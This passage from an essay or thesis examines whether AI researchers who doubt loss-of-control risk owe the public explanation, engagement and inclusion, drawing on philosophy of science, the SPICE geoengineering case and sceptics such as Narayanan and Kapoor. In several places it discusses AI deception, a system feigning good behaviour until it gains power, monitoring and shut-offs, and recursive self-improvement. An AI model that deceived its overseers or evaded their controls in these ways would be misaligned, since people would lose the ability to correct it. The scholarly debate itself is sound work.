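These conditions explain why it was wrong to ask only insiders about loss of control. Nearly everyone on the AAAI panel had worked through the same decades of slow progress, which is the most likely basis for their scepticism. Longino would expect them to miss an assumption they had all learned from the same experience. Itamar Arel, who warned that a breakthrough might come fairly soon, was not on the panel.

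Longino's conditions also limit what critics can demand. "Tempered" equality does not oblige a scientist to give a worry taken from a film the same attention as a worked-out argument. The uptake condition applies to critics too, so a critic who repeats an objection while ignoring the reply fails it, as does a scientist who never replies. A scientist who has considered a criticism and given reasons for rejecting it has done her part, even if the critic remains unpersuaded.

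Longino was describing what makes a community's beliefs count as knowledge, and she did not present her conditions as moral duties. But if sceptical scientists want the public to treat "experts think this is unlikely" as knowledge, and to give it more weight than a poll of people with a common background, they need to have exposed that judgement to criticism of this kind.

### Douglas on foreseeable error

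Heather Douglas supplies the moral part of the argument in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), which Brundage's chapter also cites. She starts from the ordinary principle that people are responsible for harm they intend and for harm they cause through recklessness or negligence. People are reckless when they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they fail to foresee what a reasonable person would have foreseen. She then asks whether scientists are exempt from this principle.

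Douglas argues that scientists have the ordinary responsibility to consider the consequences of their work, but only those their competent colleagues could reasonably foresee. She denies that the search for knowledge is valuable enough to override everything else, because society already limits research for the sake of other values, as when it protects human subjects. She thinks somebody else could in principle take over the job of considering consequences, but that person would need to watch the research closely and have the power to intervene, and scientists who value their independence would hate it.

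Public claims also have consequences, and scientists' claims have more than most because people believe them. If a scientist wrongly calls a danger negligible, governments and companies may skip precautions because of her, and she can foresee this when she speaks. A scientist who raises a false alarm is responsible in the same way for the useful work that people abandon.

AI researchers have particular reason to think they may be wrong about the future of their field. In 2005, AAAI marked its twenty-fifth anniversary with a collection of articles on the next twenty-five years of AI. According to Brundage, the collection mentioned neural networks only once, in passing, yet by 2019 they were so pervasive that journalists sometimes mistook them for the entire field. The contributors could not have been expected to predict this in detail, but anyone who forecasts the limits of AI today knows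 that leading researchers overlooked the main development of the following decade.

Douglas's argument directly supports a duty to take care in making claims, but a duty to explain them requires a further step. If a careful scientist publishes only her conclusion, nobody else can distinguish her from a careless colleague who published the same sentence. Showing the reasoning lets others catch an error before anyone acts on it, which is part of taking reasonable care when an error would do serious harm and checking takes little effort. How serious the harm must be before this applies is a matter of inductive risk. Like the frameworks, though, Douglas's argument gives more support to explaining and engaging than to including, since scientists can take care over a claim without asking the public what to study.

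### The duties in practice: the SPICE project

The best-documented attempt to apply RRI's dimensions is the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project, which three British research councils funded after a 2010 workshop. The scientists wanted to know whether particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as the dust from large volcanoes does. Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned to fly a balloon with a hose attached one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray a little water from the hose. The flight was meant to help engineers design a system that could reach about twenty kilometres.

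The water was harmless, but people objected to what the test might lead to. The research councils therefore made the flight conditional on a stage-gate review. An independent panel met in June 2011 to assess the team's response to five criteria and recommend, as Stilgoe and colleagues describe it, "whether the testbed should proceed and, if so, under what conditions".

| Criterion | Panel's finding |
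|---|---|
| The team has identified the risks and is managing them, and they are acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team communicates the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| The team has described possible applications and impacts and has ways to review them | More work needed |
| The team has ways to find out what the public and stakeholders think | More work needed |

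The scientists passed the two criteria that resemble an ordinary safety review and fell short on the three about explaining, looking ahead and listening. The preparations for dealing with the public included a briefing on "sticky questions", the awkward ones that outsiders were likely to ask. Under a duty to explain, such a briefing is useful if it helps scientists work out real answers, but not much use if it only helps them get through an interview. The way to tell is to see whether a question that nobody can answer well ever changes the plan.

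In September 2011 the councils postponed the flight so that the team could do more of this work. That month more than 50 non-governmental organisations signed a letter asking for the project to be cancelled. They saw the hose as a first step towards deploying the technology and thought that research would weaken the will to cut emissions. However, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues at Cardiff University found in discussion workshops on SPICE that almost all the participants would let the trial go ahead, though very few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles into the stratosphere. A team that listened only to organised groups would have misjudged public opinion about the test.

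In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, announced that the team had cancelled the flight. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application for similar delivery technology, which two people involved in the project had filed before it began. Watson said that the team as a whole learned of the application only a year into the work and that it made many of them uncomfortable. None of the five criteria mentioned patents, although reflexivity is supposed to cover motives and a financial interest is the most obvious motive to check.

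SPICE is good evidence that institutions can turn the dimensions of RRI into questions with definite answers, and that scientists can satisfy a safety review without answering the questions people are asking. The evidence comes partly from participants, since Stilgoe and colleagues worked alongside the project while developing their framework. SPICE is much weaker as a model for sceptical scientists. The review began after the councils had awarded the money, so the public had no part in deciding whether to pursue the research at all. The review also concerned an experiment, which a funder can delay and a team can cancel. A stage-gate can't control opinions in the same way, because a scientist needs no one's permission to tell a reporter that superintelligence is a fantasy.

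### A dispute about a forecast

An earlier argument about nanotechnology is closer to the AI case. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and warned that self-replicating ones might escape and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, an essay on the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, uses grey goo to illustrate irresponsible innovation and adds that "we should also ask ourselves how likely such a scenario is".

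The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's proposed machine for assembling molecules atom by atom was impossible. He wrote that it would need many manipulating "fingers", which would themselves be made of atoms and so would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction takes place, and too sticky to release the atoms they moved. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machinery of living cells, already show that molecules can assemble other molecules. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which restricts what they can make, and asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use instead.

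The exchange ended badly, with Smalley accusing Drexler of frightening children, but it was still far more useful than a statement that chemists were comfortable. Readers could see that the disagreement depended on whether machines could guide chemical reactions precisely without water, and they could follow the research on that question. Smalley needed only a few magazine pages to meet the duties to explain and engage. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines that could multiply out of control.

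According to Brundage's 2014 interview, people who study responsible innovation instead saw the episode as a warning against concentrating on the distant future, and turned to nearer problems such as the safety of nanoparticles. They were able to do that partly because Smalley and others had already debated the distant scenario thoroughly in public.

### Whether a collective duty binds anyone

Stilgoe and colleagues define responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship" of science and innovation. Longino's conditions also apply to communities. A sceptical scientist can fairly object that she is one person. Nobody appointed her to speak for AI research, she has her own work to do, and a duty shared by everyone may not bind any particular person.

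A research community can answer criticism only through its members, so some of them have to do it. They can't each answer every critic, because then none of them would do any research. Researchers have a larger share of the duty if they have told the public that the danger is small, have the relevant expertise, or speak for a learned society. The members of the AAAI panel therefore had a substantial share, while a student who happened to agree with them had almost none.

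Scientists can also easily share the work of explaining their views. One careful explanation can serve everyone who holds a view for the same reasons, and a busy researcher can refer people to it, but only if someone has written it. Douglas similarly argues that handing over the job of foreseeing harm relieves a scientist of it only if someone else has taken it on.

Some official and professional texts address researchers directly, as EPSRC's list of expectations does. *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence* (2024), a research strategy with British universities in mind, states that AI researchers "have a responsibility to engage with the public discourse around AI", and says this discourse is causing considerable anxiety and confusion. The word "confusion" suggests that the main task is to correct people, so even this text does not give researchers a duty to answer critics.

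The objection does succeed against an individual duty to include the public, because a single researcher cannot convene a representative sample of citizens or set a funder's priorities. She should take part when an institution asks her to, and she should not argue for keeping a subject off the agenda merely because she has already made up her mind about it. Funders, companies and learned societies are responsible for the rest.

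### Whether the duties are too vague to follow

Hardly anyone favours socially irresponsible science, so a call for responsible science may give scientists no guidance. Supporters of RRI concede much of this. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues begin *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* by admitting that the term "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". Brundage complains that most prescriptions for governing AI are too high-level to affect anyone's daily decisions. One of his examples is a principle from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, which says that AI research should aim to create beneficial intelligence rather than undirected intelligence.

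Brundage told Beckstead that the frameworks are more useful for finding good questions and some reasonable practices than for settling cases, and that users have to adjust them to each technology. By 2019 he thought his own three questions for AI researchers missed something important, so he added a fourth about how to prevent harmful uses and how developers can cooperate to publish and release systems responsibly.

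The same can be done for a scientist who rejects a forecast. An outsider could check whether she has published her reasons, whether they are specific enough for a critic to dispute one step and accept the others, whether she has replied to the best-known objection in terms its author would recognise, and whether she has named anything that would change her mind. The 2009 interim report does badly on all of these tests, and Smalley does well on most. People would still argue about borderline cases, such as how long an explanation should be or which critics are informed enough to deserve a reply. Courts have a similar problem with "reasonable care", which they have made more definite over many years by deciding particular cases.

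AI has few settled cases to learn from, and precedents from other fields may not fit. Brundage pointed out in 2014 that much technology assessment deals with middling outcomes, while people who worry about human extinction are concerned with the worst ones. The duty to include is the hardest to specify, because nobody has established how many people scientists must hear from, or how to choose them, before they can reasonably set a fear aside. The NASA events are a workable model, but they depended on an agency that had a decision to make and wanted to know what the public thought.

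## The view that scientists owe the public accurate information, not a debate on every fear

Many scientists would reject most of what the duties to explain, engage and include demand of them. In their view, a researcher who thinks a public fear is mistaken should say so accurately and plainly, correct any errors she finds, and get on with her work. They would say that she does not owe a reply to everyone who disagrees, and that the public has no right to choose which dangers she studies.

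### The case for correction

People who hold this view point to scientists' expertise and limited time. Someone who has built learning systems for twenty years knows things about how they fail that most newspaper readers do not, and a discussion that gives every opinion equal weight wastes that knowledge. A bad argument that takes a minute to post can also take her a day to answer properly, a day she could have spent on research that might make AI safer.

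Debate can also mislead an audience, as it did with climate change. In a 2004 study, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation explained it, though climate scientists were nowhere near evenly split. A sceptical AI researcher may fear that if she appears on television opposite someone who predicts extinction, viewers will assume that half of experts agree with the prediction. Her fear is reasonable, but the comparison with climate change only works if most of her colleagues agree with her, and AI researchers have no consensus like the one on warming.

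Exaggerated fear can also do harm. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned publicly and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Sinha (2026) complained in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had hijacked public discussion of AI that month, and argued that talk of superintelligence misdirects people's concern and derails policy. On this view, a scientist who corrects an exaggeration is doing a public service, much like a doctor who tells a patient that a lump is harmless. But the doctor usually has a biopsy result, and the scientist may not have comparable evidence.

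### The ACM code

The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, is the closest this view has to an official text. ACM (2018) tells members to share technical knowledge with the public and to "respectfully address inaccurate or misleading information related to computing". It also obliges them to report signs that a system might cause harm, but to assess the situation carefully first, because "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". The code does not require members to answer critics or let the public choose research topics, so sceptics can fairly cite it to argue that correcting errors is a professional duty.

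Sceptical scientists can use ACM's code against careless alarmists, but they would have to accept the rest of it too. Reassurance can be as misleading as alarm, so members should also correct colleagues who wrongly tell the public that there is nothing to worry about. ACM expects members to be honest about the limits of their competence, to be forthright about conflicts of interest, and to seek review from peers and stakeholders where appropriate. It also asks for "extraordinary care" in identifying the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, ACM wants its developers to reassess them frequently or not deploy the system, so sceptics can't use the code to argue that uncertainty about AI is a reason to relax.

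### The reasons sceptics give

Prominent sceptics have usually given the public brief reasons for their views. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 AAAI panel, said in 2015 that worrying about evil superintelligent machines was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey hostile to the sceptics, also report his view that the future is too uncertain to consider such concerns usefully. They quote a reply to the Mars comparison, which is that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI. According to the reply, a better comparison would be a plan to settle Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe.

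The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 2014 that people were confusing real advances in one part of AI with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Critics answer that a machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without feelings or a will of its own. Michael Littman, a computer scientist, compared designing safety measures for general AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, similarly told the BBC in June 2023 that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a jet engine safe.

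Littman and LeCun argued that the work was premature, an argument that grows weaker as the technology arrives. Researchers have since observed some deceptive behaviour in leading AI models, and developers routinely test for it. Because Littman gave his reason, readers can tell that it has weakened now that there is something to study.

The computer scientist Cal Newport gave a more recent version of this view after several Anthropic employees said in September 2026 that the AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to work out the missing steps by designing better versions of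 themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over" idea from the 1960s, meaning I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. But an old idea is not necessarily wrong, and this one is easier to test now than in Good's day because developers already use AI heavily to build AI.

Newport conscientiously published these points as a correction, because he feared that readers had found his first essay on the subject hard to follow. A critic can dispute his claim about language models without disputing anything else he wrote. All these sceptics therefore partly meet the duty to explain, and this view differs from the demanding one mainly over what scientists owe once a critic has replied.

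### What European researchers fear

*Responsible research and innovation: hopes and fears in the scientific community in Europe*, by Martin Carrier and Minea Gartzlaff (2019), gives some idea of how widely researchers share this attitude. It draws on interviews, mostly by video call, with 54 researchers and 32 research executives, such as deans and heads of department, in eleven countries in 2016 and 2017. The interviewers worked from a prepared list of questions but could add others. They asked, for example, whether outsiders should influence research and what responsible research looks like. Carrier and Gartzlaff then grouped the answers by theme.

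Most interviewees welcomed responsible research and innovation. They wanted their work to meet social needs and valued what stakeholders could tell them. One described a team developing home rehabilitation equipment that learned how much the company of other people mattered to patients only by talking to them. But the interviewees mostly saw the general public as an audience. They associated public engagement with lectures, open days, festivals and school visits, which they hoped would increase support for science.

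The researchers' most common worry was losing control of their research to people who did not understand it. One said that if you ask the public about environmental problems, they suggest separating paper from glass, "and we already do that". Others expected the public to demand too much, such as that science simply cure cancer. Another researcher said that new ideas often look like nonsense at first, and that having to discuss everything "with everyone from the start" would lead to bad research. Interviewees also feared that companies and politicians would bend research to their own interests, that funders would neglect basic research, and that engagement would add to their administrative work. The executives did not share these fears about outside money, and worried mainly that it would make research look biased.

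Carrier and Gartzlaff admit that their sample probably makes scientists look keener on RRI than they are. Seventy of the 86 interviewees came from universities in the project that ran the study, and people who dislike RRI are less likely to agree to talk about it. Carrier and Gartzlaff reasonably conclude that the interviewees' worries deserve more attention, since scientists outside the sample are probably more worried.

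The worries are mainly about who sets the research agenda, so they count against a duty to include the public but hardly against a duty to explain. A scientist can publish her reasons for thinking a danger remote without losing any freedom or much time. However, many interviewees thought that scientists could foresee the results of small improvements but not of innovative leaps. One recalled a bank that put up a very large building in the 1970s for its computers because nobody expected computers to shrink. If leaps are unpredictable, a sceptical scientist should be careful about promising that one will not happen.

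### Critics who may not deserve an answer

Some philosophers and historians go further and argue that answering certain critics does harm. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a small group of physicists, with support from industry and conservative think tanks, disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Governments had an excuse to wait as long as the public thought scientists were still arguing, so the campaigners did not need to win, and scientists' replies helped to prolong the dispute.

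In 2015 the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to define when dissent of this kind damages science. They proposed four conditions, which are enough when they hold together:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established scientific standards;
- the dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation, and accept risks to the public instead;
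- the risks to producers and the risks to the public fall largely on different people.

Climate denial fits all four conditions, but they fit badly if a sceptical AI scientist uses them to dismiss her critics. A critic who warns of losing control of AI is usually asking companies to bear a cost to protect the public, which is the reverse of the third condition. The conditions would better fit a researcher who played down the danger on behalf of an AI company. Even then, the second condition would be hard to establish, because researchers have no settled standards for forecasting machines that do not exist yet.

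The two disputes also differ in where specialists stand. Climate dissenters were attacking a conclusion that nearly all specialists had reached. In AI, many specialists reject the public's concern and many others share it, so neither side can treat the other as outsiders attacking settled science. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that it would be "nice" to dismiss believers in imminent superintelligence as charlatans, but wrong, because they include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records.

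In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object to the whole approach. They argue that nobody has found a reliable way to identify harmful dissent. Motives are hard to see, a critic with a bad motive can make a good point, and any test strict enough to exclude the merchants of doubt is likely to exclude some honest critics too. They would rather scientists work to earn trust and be open about the values involved in policy.

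In their introduction, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations" of people who doubt AI risk, but later they concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive. They are right to concede this, and the same limit applies to sceptics who accuse worried researchers of seeking grants or publicity. A scientist can still decline to answer a critic who misquotes her or repeats a point she has already answered, because she can check both without guessing at motives.

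Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, applied the history of manufactured doubt to AI in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought scepticism about superintelligence was mostly honest intellectual debate, but warned that large companies could have a strong profit motive to promote it to avoid regulation. He thought they would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and sincere sceptics are so easy to find. An AI company can quote respected researchers, whereas a tobacco company had to search for scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer.

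Baum's warning gives an honest sceptic a selfish reason to explain herself. If experts say only that they see little danger, a lobbyist can use that statement for any purpose. But when a sceptic has published her reasons and said what would change her mind, other people can point out where the lobbyist exaggerates them.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

One of the most thorough recent sceptical arguments is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have profound effects. But they reject the idea that it is something like a separate species that might escape human control.

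Narayanan and Kapoor spend much of the essay on the separate speed limits for inventing a method, turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and reorganising society around it. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because owners first had to rebuild them around production lines. Safety slows progress further. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could not let them learn by crashing. Failures in practice also make hospitals cautious. An American hospital tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

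On loss of control, the authors distinguish capability from power. They accept that AI will probably keep growing more capable, but they think people can keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power by using methods engineers already know: audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system only the access its task requires. People who fear superintelligence doubt that such limits would hold, so they concentrate on giving the machine the right goals.

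The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and consumes the world's resources in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give such a system important responsibilities, because it would fail in smaller jobs first. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, it would be shut down and redesigned the same day. Critics reply that a deceptive system would behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals. This is the weakest part of their essay, because it relies on organisations being careful. They themselves mention New York City's chatbot, which went into service without adequate testing and told businesses to break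 the law.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They therefore support more research and oppose drastic restrictions in the meantime. They compare misalignment to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different, because more measurement will do little to settle how events unfold. A critic could accept the asteroid comparison and still reach a more cautious conclusion, since research could also show that the risk is large.

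### Exchanges with critics

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not answered possible counterarguments point by point in *AI as Normal Technology* because that would have made the essay several times longer. They have since spent much time with their critics. In May 2025 Kapoor debated Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people at nearly everything. According to the Substack writer dkalish in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought fast progress much more likely. Kapoor expected people to keep an important role in monitoring AI, while Lifland thought AI would soon do the monitoring better. Both wanted developers to be more open about what their models can do and governments to be better prepared for shocks.

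Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied at length in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thought the dispute depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered that even a self-improving system would not become superintelligent in the sense Alexander feared, because redesigning itself would not remove external obstacles such as regulation and slow real-world testing. They admitted they should have said so more explicitly.

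Narayanan and Kapoor also disagreed with Alexander about the limits of human ability. They had predicted in their essay that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that there was no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim was about people working with tools, including AI, and not about biology. They thought trained teams using simple tools could forecast almost as accurately as is possible.

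Both predictions are specific enough to test, which is to the authors' credit. But the authors had already discounted experiments in which AI persuaded people to give small sums to charity, because people often donate willingly. Evidence that AI is an excellent fundraiser would therefore not count for much against their predictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the rest of Alexander's reply point by point, saying that it mostly talked past them and that they would probably do the same to him. They preferred moderated conversations, had held eight to ten in the previous year, and were drafting a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team on points of agreement. Live conversation probably clears up misunderstandings faster than rival essays, but it leaves less for other people to consult. In 2026 oliviahelens wrote another long rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. A reader on the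 forum LessWrong remarked that it seemed to repeat Alexander's, which oliviahelens had not seen before publishing. A full written answer to Alexander might have advanced the argument.

The authors have mostly clarified the thesis in their revisions. In the guide, they wrote that *AI as Technology* would ideally have been the title, and that they had been wrong to attribute people's sense of AI's unusual speed to a cognitive bias. They also acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

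The authors told readers that a new technical breakthrough should not make them more sceptical of the thesis, which predicts slow effects however fast capabilities grow. To show that it is wrong, critics therefore need evidence of sudden change outside the laboratory, and if they are right about the danger, that evidence could arrive too late to be useful. The authors are expanding a set of tests for AI agents into an early-warning system, which would help if they said in advance which results would change their minds.

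### Explaining without including

Narayanan and Kapoor easily meet the duty to explain. Their reasons are public, a critic can reject the argument about deception while accepting the one about factories, and readers know roughly what would count against those reasons. They also meet most of the duty to engage, although they choose the format.

They do not accept a duty to include the public, at least in deciding which dangers researchers examine. They come closest when they discuss policy, where they argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that policymakers should prefer measures acceptable to people with many different values. This would give citizens who doubt the danger some protection against rules based on it, but it does much less for citizens who fear it, who might just as reasonably reject the risk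 that companies are imposing on them.

The essay is therefore good evidence that a scientist can explain herself fully without giving up control of her research agenda, the outcome Carrier and Gartzlaff's interviewees feared most. Few other sceptics will do as much as these two, who put a great deal of work into the essay and plan to follow it with a book.

### The social scientists' objection

Social scientists will recognise the deficit model in much of this. Scientists who only correct the public will not find out whether people's worry was based on a factual error. The AAAI panel's proposal to tell people why scientists were comfortable had this fault. So does part of *Responsible science communication can be a catalyst for trust in technology*, a post on the OECD's AI website by staff of the consultancy EY. They recommend avoiding jargon partly because doing so builds support for technology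 by "reducing resistance and risk perceptions". That would be a good result only if people had overestimated the risks.

The best reply is that some fears rest on factual errors, which somebody has to correct. The same post disputes a popular claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of AI, noting that the figure came from only 162 respondents. Anyone can check that correction, and it helps worried and unworried readers alike. Correction can also involve an exchange with the public. Carrier and Gartzlaff suggest deliberative polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, in which citizens study balanced material and then question experts before giving their opinions. Their interviewees complained mainly that the public lacked background knowledge, and this method lets scientists supply it without assuming that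 informed people will stop worrying.

The reply works less well for forecasts. A doctor who says a vaccine does not cause autism can cite large studies, so her conclusion is accurate information on its own. A researcher who says people will not lose control of AI is making a judgement that other well-informed researchers dispute. If she owes the public accurate information, she has to report that disagreement and say what her own judgement depends on. She may still refuse to debate every critic, but by her own standard she can't tell the public only that experts are not worried.

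## The view that debating distant AI dangers crowds out people harmed now

Some critics object to scientists debating whether people could lose control of AI, whichever side the scientists take. They argue that a few powerful people put distant catastrophes on the agenda, and that discussing them takes time away from people AI already harms, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased program.

In responsible research and innovation terms, this is a complaint about inclusion, specifically about who framed the question. If executives and famous scientists made long-term fears the topic, a researcher who responds to those fears may not have listened to the public at all.

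### Who put extinction on the agenda

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. In May, heads of AI companies and academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Between the letter and the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that people were presenting science fiction as science, when experts had been warning about present harms for years.

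That June the editors of *Nature* published an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) quotes their complaint that such talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the discussion.

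Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch staff have studied algorithmic discrimination, the working conditions of people who train AI, and chatbots whose election safeguards failed to recognise regional candidates in Germany. The paper criticises how many people reason about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with general human-level abilities. It argues that once people treat AGI as inevitable, they ask how to align it with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it.

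The paper also objects to the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. A 1 per cent chance of it then counts as ten billion lives, more than everyone now alive, and outweighs any present injustice. A figure like that 1 per cent is usually somebody's personal judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by repeated trials. The calculation also leaves out rights and dignity, which are hard to express as numbers, though it looks neutral because nobody favours extinction.

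This is a fair criticism of longtermism, but many people who fear losing control of AI are not longtermists. Someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years is worried about people who are already alive. The paper is also inconsistent about the danger. It says it takes long-term risks seriously and rejects only an exclusive focus on AGI, yet it concludes that what is at stake is "not whether humanity survives an abstract future intelligence".

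The most notable recent support comes from responsible innovation researchers at University College London. After surveying AI researchers, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues wrote in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that "a few powerful voices" dominate public debate and push it towards extreme promises and threats. They recommended that policymakers and researchers work together on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Jack Stilgoe, one of the researchers, also co-wrote the 2013 framework with the four dimensions.

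The critics are right that people with money and connections have promoted the long-term fears. AlgorithmWatch's paper cites Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on AI catastrophe, whose fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

But powerful people also make the opposite argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, who said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. It also cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and criticised the focus on doomsday at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. An executive who wants to avoid rules on either present or future systems can point to the dangers of the other, so we can't tell which fear the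 public holds from who voices it.

### Anticipation and prediction

The frameworks' distinction between anticipation and prediction supports this view better. Much talk of AI catastrophe consists of predictions, such as the year superintelligence will arrive or the percentage chance of doom. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise earlier surveys for asking researchers for such figures, because the figures hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. A forecast can also narrow people's choices. A minister who hears that AGI will arrive by a certain year may plan for its arrival and neglect policies that could delay it or lead to a different kind of AI.

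Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for this habit in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The reviewers borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional". For example, a writer might begin with "if a machine could improve itself without limit" and a few pages later discuss what governments must do about that machine, treating the condition as met without having argued that it will be.

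Bareis and colleagues have weaker evidence that such thinking has locked governments into particular policies. One of their examples is a Californian bill on catastrophic risk, which the governor vetoed. They also say the investor Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to US policymaking, but he is one of the best-known opponents of people who fear AI catastrophe.

They propose studying what any such future would require, including who owns the infrastructure and who depends on it, before discussing the worst possible outcome. A sceptical scientist could usefully do this, and if she found one of the requirements unlikely, she would have a reason to publish.

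None of this justifies dropping the subject. In scenario work, people who worry that one future dominates the discussion can add others. A scientist who rules out loss of control before the exercise begins has also settled on one future, in which people keep control. The UCL recommendation therefore fits badly with the framework Stilgoe helped write, under which researchers should explore "what if" questions early.

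A charitable reader could take the recommendation as an objection to a few people's forecasts, and assume that the UCL researchers would welcome a wider group exploring scenarios. That reading fits the 2013 framework and the researchers' call for new forms of public dialogue. But "speculating on future potential risks" also reasonably describes what anticipation involves.

### The distraction argument

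Critics of long-term fears usually make the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of it from the *Nature* editorial, a blog post and press interviews, and set it out in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk, by which they mainly mean human extinction, has four effects:
   - it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
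   - it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - it leads politicians to concentrate legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They concluded that the argument largely lacks support. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers should know this, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

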